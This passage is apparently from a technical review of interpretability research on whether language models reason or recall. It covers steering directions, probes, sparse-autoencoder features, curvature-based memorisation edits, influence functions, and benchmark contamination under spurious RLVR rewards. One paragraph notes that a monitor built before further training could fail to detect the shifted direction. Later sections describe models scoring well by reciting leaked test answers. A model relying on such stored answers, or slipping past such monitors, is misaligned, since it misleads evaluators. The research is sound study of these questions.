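The starting accuracy was zero because the researchers selected questions the model had answered incorrectly, so steering could not lower it. An intervention that made the model pick a different option at random would have raised accuracy to about 0.11, or one in nine. The observed 0.21 is higher, but the fair comparison is with random steering on the same questions.

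### Suppressing the direction on GSM-Symbolic

The experiment that bears most directly on how the models reach their answers compares GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, an altered version of it. When Hong and colleagues steered the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell further on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. With mild suppression (α = −0.05), GSM8K scores rose slightly. Hong and colleagues infer that GSM8K may have leaked into the training data, which would let the models still solve its problems from memory.

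We would expect this if the direction controlled reasoning, but also if GSM-Symbolic were harder. Długosz and colleagues found that its problems contain larger numbers than the originals, and almost any disturbance might do more damage to a harder calculation. Testing random directions would help distinguish these explanations too, as would using altered problems with numbers the same size as those in the originals.

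The same experiment also provides the best evidence that the direction affects how the models answer, and that the effect suits the type of question. In all four models, increasing α raised accuracy on the maths problems, and decreasing it raised accuracy on the memory questions from MMLU-Pro. General damage to a network would lower accuracy on both.

The direction could still be a switch between two styles of answer, one that works with the quantities in the question and one that states a known fact, as in the sound wave example. Either style can involve both inference and retrieval. A more direct test would steer a model on a question such as the one about Dallas, then replace Texas with California in the model's internal representations. If the direction controls inference, the swap should change the answer more often after steering towards reasoning and less often after steering towards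 memory.

### The direction after further training

Some researchers already use the direction in training. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, added it to reinforcement learning on maths problems. In the standard method they started from, called GRPO, a model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Xia and colleagues adjusted the scores according to which side of the direction an answer's activations fell on:

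reasoning side: reward = r + λ₊ν

memory side: reward = r − λ₋ν

r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and λ₊ and λ₋ set the size of the adjustment. ν, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the answer would change the model in ways that the reasoning-side answers would not. A correct answer on the memory side can therefore receive a smaller reward than one on the reasoning side.

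Qwen3-4B solved 83.0% of the MATH500 problems after this training, compared with 77.4% after ordinary GRPO. Another method that also rewards unusual answers but ignores the direction reached 79.3%. The direction may account for the difference between the two methods, but higher scores don't show that it tracks reasoning. Xia and colleagues again based their labels partly on GPT-4o's ratings, split at 0.5.

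They computed the direction once, before training, and kept it fixed. They justify this by arguing that GRPO penalises large departures from the original model, which should preserve the geometry of the residual stream. Nabi tested this kind of assumption by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that somebody else had trained with GRPO on GSM8K. The cosine between the directions before and after training, which would be 1 if they coincided and 0 if they were perpendicular, averaged only 0.453 across the layers. Its lowest value was 0.17, around layer 15.

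A direction recomputed from the trained model still separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 1.00. Training had changed how the model encoded the information without removing it, so a monitor built before training could fail to detect it.

How serious this is depends on how well the old direction separates the questions in the trained model, which Nabi doesn't report. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so a good part of the old direction survived. The change also extended beyond this direction. Activations for the same question moved further apart with depth, until their average cosine was 0.49 in the last layer. Nabi didn't measure how far unrelated directions turned, so the whole representation may have rotated together.

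Even without further training, the direction depends somewhat on how it is estimated. In the original model, Nabi compared the difference in means with the direction that a probe learned from the same questions. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.85 and fell to about 0.73 in the middle layers, where both directions separated the groups almost perfectly. Many directions can separate the groups, and the classification score does not show which of them the model uses, if any.

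The study covers one small model and one trained version, and it includes no interventions. Nabi points out that it doesn't show that the method of Xia and colleagues fails. They trained larger models and may have kept them closer to the starting point.

### How deep a probe has to look

Another possible signature is the layer at which information about the answer appears. It might appear earlier for recall if recalling a fact takes fewer steps than solving a problem. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared recall with problem solving in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

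Their probes predicted how consistent a model's answers would be, not whether it was reasoning or recalling, or whether its answers were right. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers and measured how much the meanings varied. A probe then used the activation at the end of the question to predict whether the variation would be above or below the median. The probe's onset was the first depth at which its AUROC reached 0.65 and stayed at least that high at the next depth tested.

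On average, the onset came at 7% of the model's depth for factual questions and at 28% for maths problems. The evidence for the gap is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues' preregistered test used only five depths, and a stricter check of its result gave a p-value of 0.052. They then designed a finer test with 21 depths, which gave a p-value of 0.004.

The table lists the onsets for every combination of model and question set with a valid probe, along with the results for a TF-IDF classifier like Nabi's.

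| Question set | Onsets (% of depth) | AUROC of word counts | Probe beat word counts at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, well-known subjects | 5, 5, 5 | 0.79–0.88 | 0 of 3 |
| PopQA, obscure subjects | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.79–0.89 | 1 of 4 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 5, 5, 15, 15 | 0.67–0.80 | 1 of 4 |
| GSM8K | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 0.50–0.63 | 4 of 4 |
| MATH, easier levels | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 0.59–0.72 | 3 of 5 |
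| MATH, harder levels | 5, 5, 5, 15 | 0.65–0.74 | 2 of 4 |

In 9 of the 11 factual cases, the probe did no better at its onset than word counts, so an early onset in those cases doesn't show that the model had already looked anything up. Some subjects and phrasings may be associated with inconsistent answers, and a probe can detect the subject and phrasing from the first layers.

The maths results also fit poorly with the idea that depth measures reasoning. The hardest problems, which presumably need the most reasoning, had onsets almost as early as the factual questions. Most of the gap between maths and factual questions comes from GSM8K and some of the easier MATH results. Onset seems to depend more on how well the wording predicts consistency. On GSM8K, where word counts predicted little, the probes needed much deeper layers. The probes did pick up a signal there that the word counts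 missed, though their AUROC at onset was only between 0.66 and 0.72. That signal might be an early sign of how the calculation will go, or just a better estimate of the problem's difficulty.

### "Reasoning features" that respond to words

Researchers have also searched for reasoning among the features of sparse autoencoders, where each feature is meant to represent one concept. They usually run a model on text that contains reasoning and on other text, then keep the features whose activity differs most between the two. This applies the logic of difference in means to one feature at a time, and it has the same weakness, which is that the selected features may respond to words common in written reasoning, such as "wait" and "therefore", rather than to the reasoning itself.

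*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect sparse autoencoders to have trouble identifying reasoning features. A sparse autoencoder is penalized for activity, so it tends to drop small components. In the paper's simplified model, a piece of reasoning consists of one fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and content that varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. With a penalty of strength λ, the best code shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero.

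Suppose the cue and the content each have size 1, and the content is spread over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 along each. With λ = 0.6, the autoencoder reduces the cue to 0.7 and keeps less than 0.3% of the content's squared size. The model is deliberately crude, and Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their experiments.

They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text. They then took a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, counting weak effects. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most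 detail, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect.

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words. Gemini guessed what each feature detected, wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways meant to leave it inactive. The researchers measured the activations and let Gemini revise its attempts up to ten times. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of "We are given".

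The results for inserted words are more convincing because the procedure is simple and identical for every feature. The second test is very demanding, since a capable model that gets ten attempts might find exceptions for features that track other concepts reasonably well. Gemini also made the final classification. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast, so a model could still represent reasoning across many features.

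The models in these experiments were also reading reasoning they had not written. A feature that responds to such text may have little to do with how a model derives its own answers.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They don't treat this as strong evidence either way, since earlier work had improved scores on such tests just by manipulating words. The same caution applies to the gains Hong and colleagues obtained by steering.

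The direction isn't a sparse autoencoder feature, so these results don't refute the claim that it separates reasoning from recall. But the word test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could add irrelevant numbers to factual questions, or write out the numbers in maths problems as words, and measure how far the projections move.

### Separate parts for recall and reasoning

If recall and reasoning were distinct processes, it might be possible to damage one and spare the other. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025). They gave the model 30 recall questions, such as one about the capital of France, and 30 reasoning questions, including puzzles about the grammar of rare languages. They identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on one type of question, then disabled them.

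Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling the same number of random components lowered each by about 2%. This intervention is better designed than the steering experiment because it shows opposite patterns of damage and includes a random control.

The evidence is thin, however. With 30 questions of each type, a drop of 15 points is only four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions require hardly any reasoning. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. The paper also describes early layers as serving recall and later ones reasoning, but its own cross-validation classifies only layers 1, 2 and 18 as specialised for reasoning. Since the labels again come from the type of question,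 the components may be specialised for grammar puzzles and capitals rather than for reasoning and recall.

Evidence from small networks gives a reason to doubt that recall and reasoning are separate modes. In the relationship task of Du and colleagues, removing information about the bridge entity weakened memorised wrong answers as well as derived ones. An answer that is both remembered and dependent on a derivation is hard to place on a single scale from memory to reasoning.

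## Loss curvature and the influence of training data

Researchers looking for a reasoning direction or separate recall components first have to sort questions by type. Two other methods start from the training data instead. One measures how widely a model uses each part of its weights across many texts, and the other estimates which training documents made a particular answer more likely.

### Curvature for one example and for many

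Moving a trained network's weights slightly usually raises its loss, and curvature measures how steeply it rises. For a small step of size d in a direction with curvature c, the increase is about

½cd²

A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by 0.005 if it is 1. Directions with high curvature are called sharp, and those with low curvature are called flat.

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved. A small change to the relevant weights is enough to destroy an exact memory. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that the relationship between memorisation and curvature reverses when the loss is averaged over many examples.

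Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 examples that all rely on one shared mechanism, and it has also memorised one of them using a direction that no other example needs. In the direction of the shared mechanism, the loss curvature is 2 for every example, so the average is also 2. In the memorised direction, the curvature is 100 for the memorised example and 0 for the other 999, so the average is 0.1. The curvature in the memorised direction is therefore fifty times higher than in the shared direction for the memorised example, but twenty times lower when averaged over all the examples.

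Different memorised examples use different directions, so their curvature doesn't accumulate in any one direction. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected the flat directions of a language model to hold mostly memorised text.

### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

A full description of curvature requires a table with one number for every pair of weights. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs contains 40 million weights, so its table would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates this table using two much smaller ones.

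For each token, let a be the vector of activations entering the weight matrix. Let g be the gradient at its output, which records how the loss would respond to a change in each output. The gradient for the weights is then the product gaᵀ. Multiplying this gradient by itself and averaging over many tokens gives the Fisher information matrix F, a standard substitute for the curvature. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

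F = mean(ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ) ≈ mean(ggᵀ) ⊗ mean(aaᵀ) = G ⊗ A

G is the covariance of the gradients and A is the covariance of the activations, both computed without subtracting the mean. The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For the matrix above, G and A together have only 116 million entries. The approximation treats activations and gradients as independent.

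Each table has main directions (eigenvectors), each with a strength (eigenvalue). Pairing a direction from A with one from G picks out a component of the weight matrix that takes input along the A direction and produces output along the G direction. The component's estimated curvature is the product of the two strengths. If G has strengths 5 and 1, and A has strengths 4 and 1, the four components have estimated curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1.

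### Removing the flat components

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied this to OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. They estimated G and A from about 20 million tokens, then edited two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. In each matrix, they kept components in order of curvature, highest first, until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. In the small example above, the total is 30, so the threshold is 18 and only the first of the four components would be kept.

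The test of recitation used passages from the training data that the original model could continue word for word. Given the first 64 tokens, the original model reproduced the next 48 exactly for 99.9% of the passages, and the edited model did so for 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns from a list of passages to forget, the model still recited 6.0% of the training passages and 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

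Estimating the curvature requires no list of memorised passages, but Merullo and colleagues used one to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

Measuring curvature may not be necessary for this result. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, which uses no data and discards the smallest components of the weight matrix (its lowest singular values). It left 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter version of the model, where the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotations and the simpler edit left 39.6%.

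The researchers found better evidence that the flat components hold memories by training an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the curvature edit, the classifier reproduced 81.6% of the random labels and gave the correct label for 10.5% of the same images. After the edit, it reproduced 3.5% of the random labels and gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images. As in the small networks trained on wrong sums, the memorised answers had been masking a rule that the network had learned.

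### Which abilities survive

The edited language model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on open-book questions, which come with a text containing the answer. It kept 74% to 86% on closed-book questions about facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The table gives individual scores in percent, including those for two arithmetic-heavy tasks that fell further than the range for mathematics.

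| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 82.4 | 82.8 | 100 |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| TriviaQA without the article | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 63 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40 |

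The two TriviaQA scores are useful to compare because the questions are of the same kind and the tests differ only in whether the prompt includes the article. After the edit, the model kept more of its ability to read an answer from the prompt than to produce one from memory.

Some of the logic scores started near chance, so they could not fall much further. Accuracy went from 54.0% to 52.0% on a test of formal fallacies (chance is 50%) and from 15.2% to 16.8% on tracking seven shuffled objects (chance is about 14%). Web of Lies, which resembles the Knights and Knaves puzzles, is stronger evidence that logic survives, because the model remained far above chance on it.

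The drop in arithmetic accuracy doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet it left GSM8K at 61.0% and multi-step arithmetic at 27.2%. The paper doesn't report these scores for the simpler edit, so it's unclear whether arithmetic depends on flat components in particular or just on small ones.

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same steps, finding 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. When it added 20 + 80 + 160, the original model got 260 and the edited one got 220. The edited model still planned the solution and multiplied correctly, but it got the final sum wrong. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter account of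 the work, attributes the drop on maths benchmarks largely to errors of this kind. However, the researchers chose this example, and some of the edited model's solutions differed more from the original's.

### Flat components need not be memories

Merullo and colleagues write that flat directions could hold precise and sophisticated structure, such as the number helix, instead of memories or narrow heuristics. Removing a delicate mechanism that few texts use would cause the same errors as removing a table of stored sums, so the edit doesn't show that the model had memorised its sums.

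Some memorized content can also survive the edit. The edited model still continued the opening of the US Constitution correctly. Given the start of the first Harry Potter book, it recited "Privet Drive" but then inserted "London". It also retained common facts much better than rare ones. Accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by only a few points. The ordering of facts by frequency is only approximate, but this pattern would be expected if curvature measures how widely a model uses a component. In that case, a fact that appears in many texts can be mistaken for a shared mechanism, and a general method that few texts require for a memory.

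Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, followed up this work using networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's Fisher matrix without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy on the photographs was near its maximum, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their trained labels. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions.

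They also trained a classifier on photographs with 10% of the labels wrong. When they estimated the curvature from correctly labelled photographs alone, the sharp directions favoured the true labels. Including the mislabelled photographs removed this separation for the network as a whole, although some layers still showed it. This is a problem for language models because nobody can remove everything a model has memorised from the text used to estimate curvature.

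The inversion also appeared in small transformers that had to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. Late in training, these networks did worse on new rules because they had memorised the ones they trained on. Removing flat directions from one layer's MLP recovered about half of the performance they had lost, while removing them from the same layer's attention only made performance worse. Bernstein and colleagues therefore confirm that curvature can separate memorised solutions from general ones, but not in every layer or for every choice of data.

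### Tracing an answer to training documents

Retraining a model without a document would show directly how far an answer depends on it, but this is impossible for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model:

influence of document d on answer y = ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on the document, which shows how learning from it changes the weights. ∇L(y) is the gradient of the loss on the answer. If the two point in similar directions, the document made the answer more likely and the score is positive. H is the curvature of the training loss. Its inverse gives extra weight to flat directions, where few other documents constrain the weights.

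In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated H with EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC. For each answer, they ranked 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens.

Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions, writing out its steps for the maths. Both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. For (90, 20) and (94, 64), the slope is 44 divided by 4, or 11. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91.

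### Facts and procedures

If a model retrieves its answers, documents containing those answers should have a large influence. Ruis and colleagues searched the most influential documents for the answers and, for the slope questions, for explanations of the method.

| What the search found | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a factual question, in the top 500 documents | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
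| The answer to a maths question, in the top 500 documents | 7.4% of questions | 0% of questions |
| A method for calculating slopes, in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

The methods appeared as formulas or code, such as a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line. Individual documents also had less influence on the maths answers than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

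The researchers then correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. In the 35B model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions correlated more strongly than any slope question did with a question of another type. A document that helped with one slope question therefore tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions almost never showed this overlap. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to the maths questions is unlike retrieval and relies on procedures learned from many documents.

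The control questions support this. One gave the slope of a line as −22 and then asked for the slope. It used the same key word as the real questions but required no calculation. Such questions mostly didn't show the same correlations, so a shared topic is not enough to explain the result.

Shared formatting explains some of the correlation, however. Two slope solutions with identical layouts had a correlation of 0.89, while another two that reached the same answer but used different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. For the linear equations, only 34 of 190 pairs exceeded the highest correlation with a control question, and Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the similarity between these pairs to superficial features.

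The missing maths answers are also weaker evidence than they appear in the table. A model can't be influenced by an answer that isn't in its training data. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, so those documents were available but had little influence. For the slope and equation questions, they found only three such steps. The contrast with factual questions therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic questions.

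The sample may also have missed rare but highly influential documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple calculations, because the top-ranked documents were mostly relevant. Their scores leave out the attention layers and the fine-tuning on instructions. The researchers describe their results as evidence rather than proof.

### Checking influence by retraining

Ruis and colleagues tested their influence scores on fine-tuning, where retraining is feasible. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed the 2,000 ranked most influential and repeated the fine-tuning on the rest. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 examples at random. The scores clearly identified useful examples, but fine-tuning on a small dataset is a much easier case than pretraining.

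Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test on pretraining. They point out that earlier work, including the study by Ruis and colleagues, had not verified that the highest-ranked documents contained the property the model had learned. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that could teach a particular fact or rule of grammar. If the retrained model no longer knew that fact or rule, the removed sentences had taught it, and an influence function should rank them highly.

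On average, the removed sentences scored higher than others, but the results for individual facts were poor. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at best 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, compared with 35% for a model trained on other public text. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the scoring favours very short texts.

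Sentences about Paris alone may well help a model learn that it is the capital of France, so not all of these are errors. But if the top of the ranking often lacks a fact the model has learned, failing to find an answer there doesn't show that the model never memorised it. This weakens the 0% result for maths in the 35B model more than it weakens the comparison with factual questions, which used the same method. Sindlinger and colleagues' models are much smaller than Command R, and influence functions may behave differently at larger scales.

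### From tasks to single answers

In both methods' results, closed-book facts depend on narrower resources than general procedures do. The curvature results show less reliance on widely used weights, and the influence scores show more reliance on specific documents. The results for mathematics seem to conflict, because it lies close to recitation on the curvature scale but looks unlike retrieval in the influence scores. The sheep problem suggests an explanation. A written solution contains both a procedure and several small calculations, and the edit damaged one calculation but left the procedure intact. Influence scores cover the whole solution, which is mostly the wording of the procedure, and Ruis and colleagues note that the numbers hardly affect the correlations. Their result could therefore be right about where the steps come from but reveal little about how the model gets from 20 +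 80 + 160 to 260.

Neither method can label a single answer as derived or retrieved. The edit uses curvature averaged over millions of tokens, so a flat component doesn't belong to any particular answer. Bernstein and colleagues found that, in the first layer of the classifier trained with wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same ratio at every level of curvature. A derived answer may become wrong after the edit because it relied on one remembered fact that was lost, and a retrieved answer may stay right because it comes from a very common memory.

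Bernstein and colleagues tried a version for single examples. They calculated the curvature for one image, removed its sharpest directions from the network, and checked whether the network still classified that image correctly. Ordinary photographs passed this test more often than noise images, but some images of both kinds passed. Nobody has shown that the test works for a language model's answers.

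An influence function ranks training documents separately for each answer, but no threshold score separates influence from retrieval. The rankings also depend heavily on the model. For the 36 questions that both Command R models received, the average correlation between the two models' document scores was only 0.02. For one of the 35B model's slope questions, the most influential document was a web page about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

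## Remembered answers to leaked test questions

Leaked test questions allow a better-controlled comparison than questions of different types. When researchers compare maths problems with factual questions, as in the search for a single reasoning direction, any difference they find may come from the type of question. With leaked questions, both groups can be competition problems of the same style and difficulty, and ideally they differ only in whether they were in the model's training data. If researchers split a test at random and train a model on one half, a systematic difference between the halves must come from that training.

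For most released models, outsiders don't know which questions leaked. They have to infer it from the model's behaviour, and the results depend heavily on the method they use.

### Seen, stored and retrieved

One problem in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, gives the inequality −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8, which can be rewritten as a < x < b, and asks for a + b. The answer is 4. Someone who calls this question contaminated may mean exposure, storage or retrieval. Exposure means that the question was in the model's training data. Storage means that the model has stored the answer, so the question alone makes 4 more likely before any algebra. Retrieval means that the stored 4, not the algebra, determined what the model wrote on this occasion.

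Training on a question, storing its answer and using the stored answer each need separate evidence. A model can be trained on a question without storing the answer, and it can store the answer but still derive it. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, cites earlier work by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorised leaked test items without this changing their answers. In the small networks trained on wrong answers, a wrong output showed that the network had retrieved it. But the stored answers to leaked test questions are mostly correct, so retrieval and derivation produce the same output.

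### How many copies a model needs

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text to which they had added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. This set contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and MATH-500 is drawn from it. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

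These models were reciting memorized answers. When the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, accuracy never exceeded 0.04%.

Even a single copy affected the loss, however. Almost all the contaminated models predicted the test solutions better than unlimited training on clean text would allow, according to a curve the researchers fitted to their uncontaminated models. The comparison with unlimited training is an extrapolation, but it shows how exposure to a solution can affect a model's loss without enabling the model to retrieve that solution during the test. A loss-based detector could therefore correctly identify a leaked question even though the leak did not improve the model's score.

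The length of the solution matters because a model that recites has to get every token right. If it strays from the memorised text with a constant probability of 1% per token, it finishes a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues use a more general formula for the probability of completing a solution of T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

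E is the part of the loss that stays constant from token to token. A sets the size of a second part that shrinks as the model gets further into the text, and α sets how fast it shrinks. A large E makes long solutions practically impossible to recite. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the probability of reciting a solution levels off above zero as the solution gets longer, so a model that gets through the opening can continue almost indefinitely.

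Models recite less reliably when they choose tokens more randomly. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks others more often. For the largest model, after training on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

These models were too small to solve competition problems, so they could succeed only by reciting. A larger model might store just the final answer and write new working that leads to it. The length of the original solution would then matter much less. Researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba, does this.

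### Training with useless rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is supposed to improve a model by rewarding its correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, by 13.8 with rewards for using the right answer format, and by 24.1 with rewards for matching a wrong answer. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points in the published version of the paper.

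Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever they brought out must already have been in the model. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a detail of GRPO, the training method they used. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops encouraging an increase once the ratio passes a limit. If the limit is 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never does, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. The limit therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones, so even random rewards push the model towards what it already tends to write. One such tendency may be writing Python code in the middle of a solution, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B does in many published examples.

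In a related explanation, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The researchers believe that their training problems don't overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data, so leaked training problems are unlikely to explain their results, but the test questions could still have leaked.

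Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization? Unreliable Results of Reinforcement Learning Due to Data Contamination*, gave Qwen2.5 models only the opening of each MATH-500 question, and the models could often complete the question and answer it correctly. Two other sets of competition problems, AMC and AIME, also showed signs of contamination. They then built a clean test, RandomCalculation, from newly generated arithmetic problems and repeated the training with several kinds of spurious reward, including a coin flip and a reward for every wrong answer. Accurate rewards were crucial for improvement on the clean problems.

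If a model can complete a truncated test question, that is good evidence that it saw the question in training. If it also answers correctly when given only part of the question, that is good evidence that it stored the answer. Neither result shows that the model retrieves the stored answer when it is given the whole question and writes out a solution. The two explanations are also compatible, because if training amplifies whatever a model is already inclined to write, it will amplify stored answers along with useful habits.

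A model's habits alone can have a large effect on its accuracy. A follow-up paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. This is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. The paper also notes that the benefit from spurious rewards doesn't generalise to other models.

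### The anchor-adapter circuit

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for signs that it was retrieving stored answers. They compared the original model with the version that Shao and colleagues had trained on incorrect rewards. They treated the MATH-500 and MinervaMath tests as contaminated and used LiveMathBench, a more recent set of problems, as a clean control. They classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times.

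Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. As training went on, the correct answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text of questions and answers became less predictable. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both the answers and the full text became less predictable. They call Qwen's pattern the Perplexity Paradox and take it as a sign that the model had formed a shortcut from questions to memorised answers.

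The pattern is weak evidence for a shortcut. RLVR trains a model on its own outputs, not on the questions, so the model can easily get worse at predicting questions, as all three models did. Correct answers should also become more predictable as a model gets better at solving problems. They stayed unpredictable on LiveMathBench, but accuracy there hardly improved.

Yan and colleagues then used activation patching. They copied activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement returned. Copying MLP activations restored much more of it than copying attention-head activations. The effect was high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. The activations for leaked and stable questions moved apart fastest at the end of this plateau, in layers 18 to 20, and a probe separated the two groups best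 at layer 20.

The researchers call layers 18 to 20 the functional anchor, which triggers retrieval of the stored answer, and the later layers structural adapters. When they replaced parts of the MLP weights with averages, the effect on the model's predictions peaked around layers 21 and 22 for two of the three weight matrices. They infer that these layers reorganise the activations to accommodate the anchor's signal.

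Llama and OLMo showed no comparable recovery under patching, but they had gained almost nothing from the training, so there was hardly any improvement to recover. Qwen3-8B is a better comparison because it could complete truncated questions and improved a great deal after spurious training. It didn't show Qwen2.5's patching pattern either. Yan and colleagues attribute this to weaker contamination.

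### A failed retrieval or an algebra mistake

The question about −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 is one of the paper's main examples. Yan and colleagues sampled two solutions from the trained model, one ending in the correct answer, 4, and the other in 3. They used the logit lens to follow both answers through the layers. In the correct run, the MLP in layer 19 gave an early signal for 4, and the one in layer 23 strongly promoted it. In the wrong run, the signal in layer 19 was weaker, but the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 still promoted 4. Yan and colleagues conclude that the memory was present in both runs but the anchor failed to trigger it in the wrong one.

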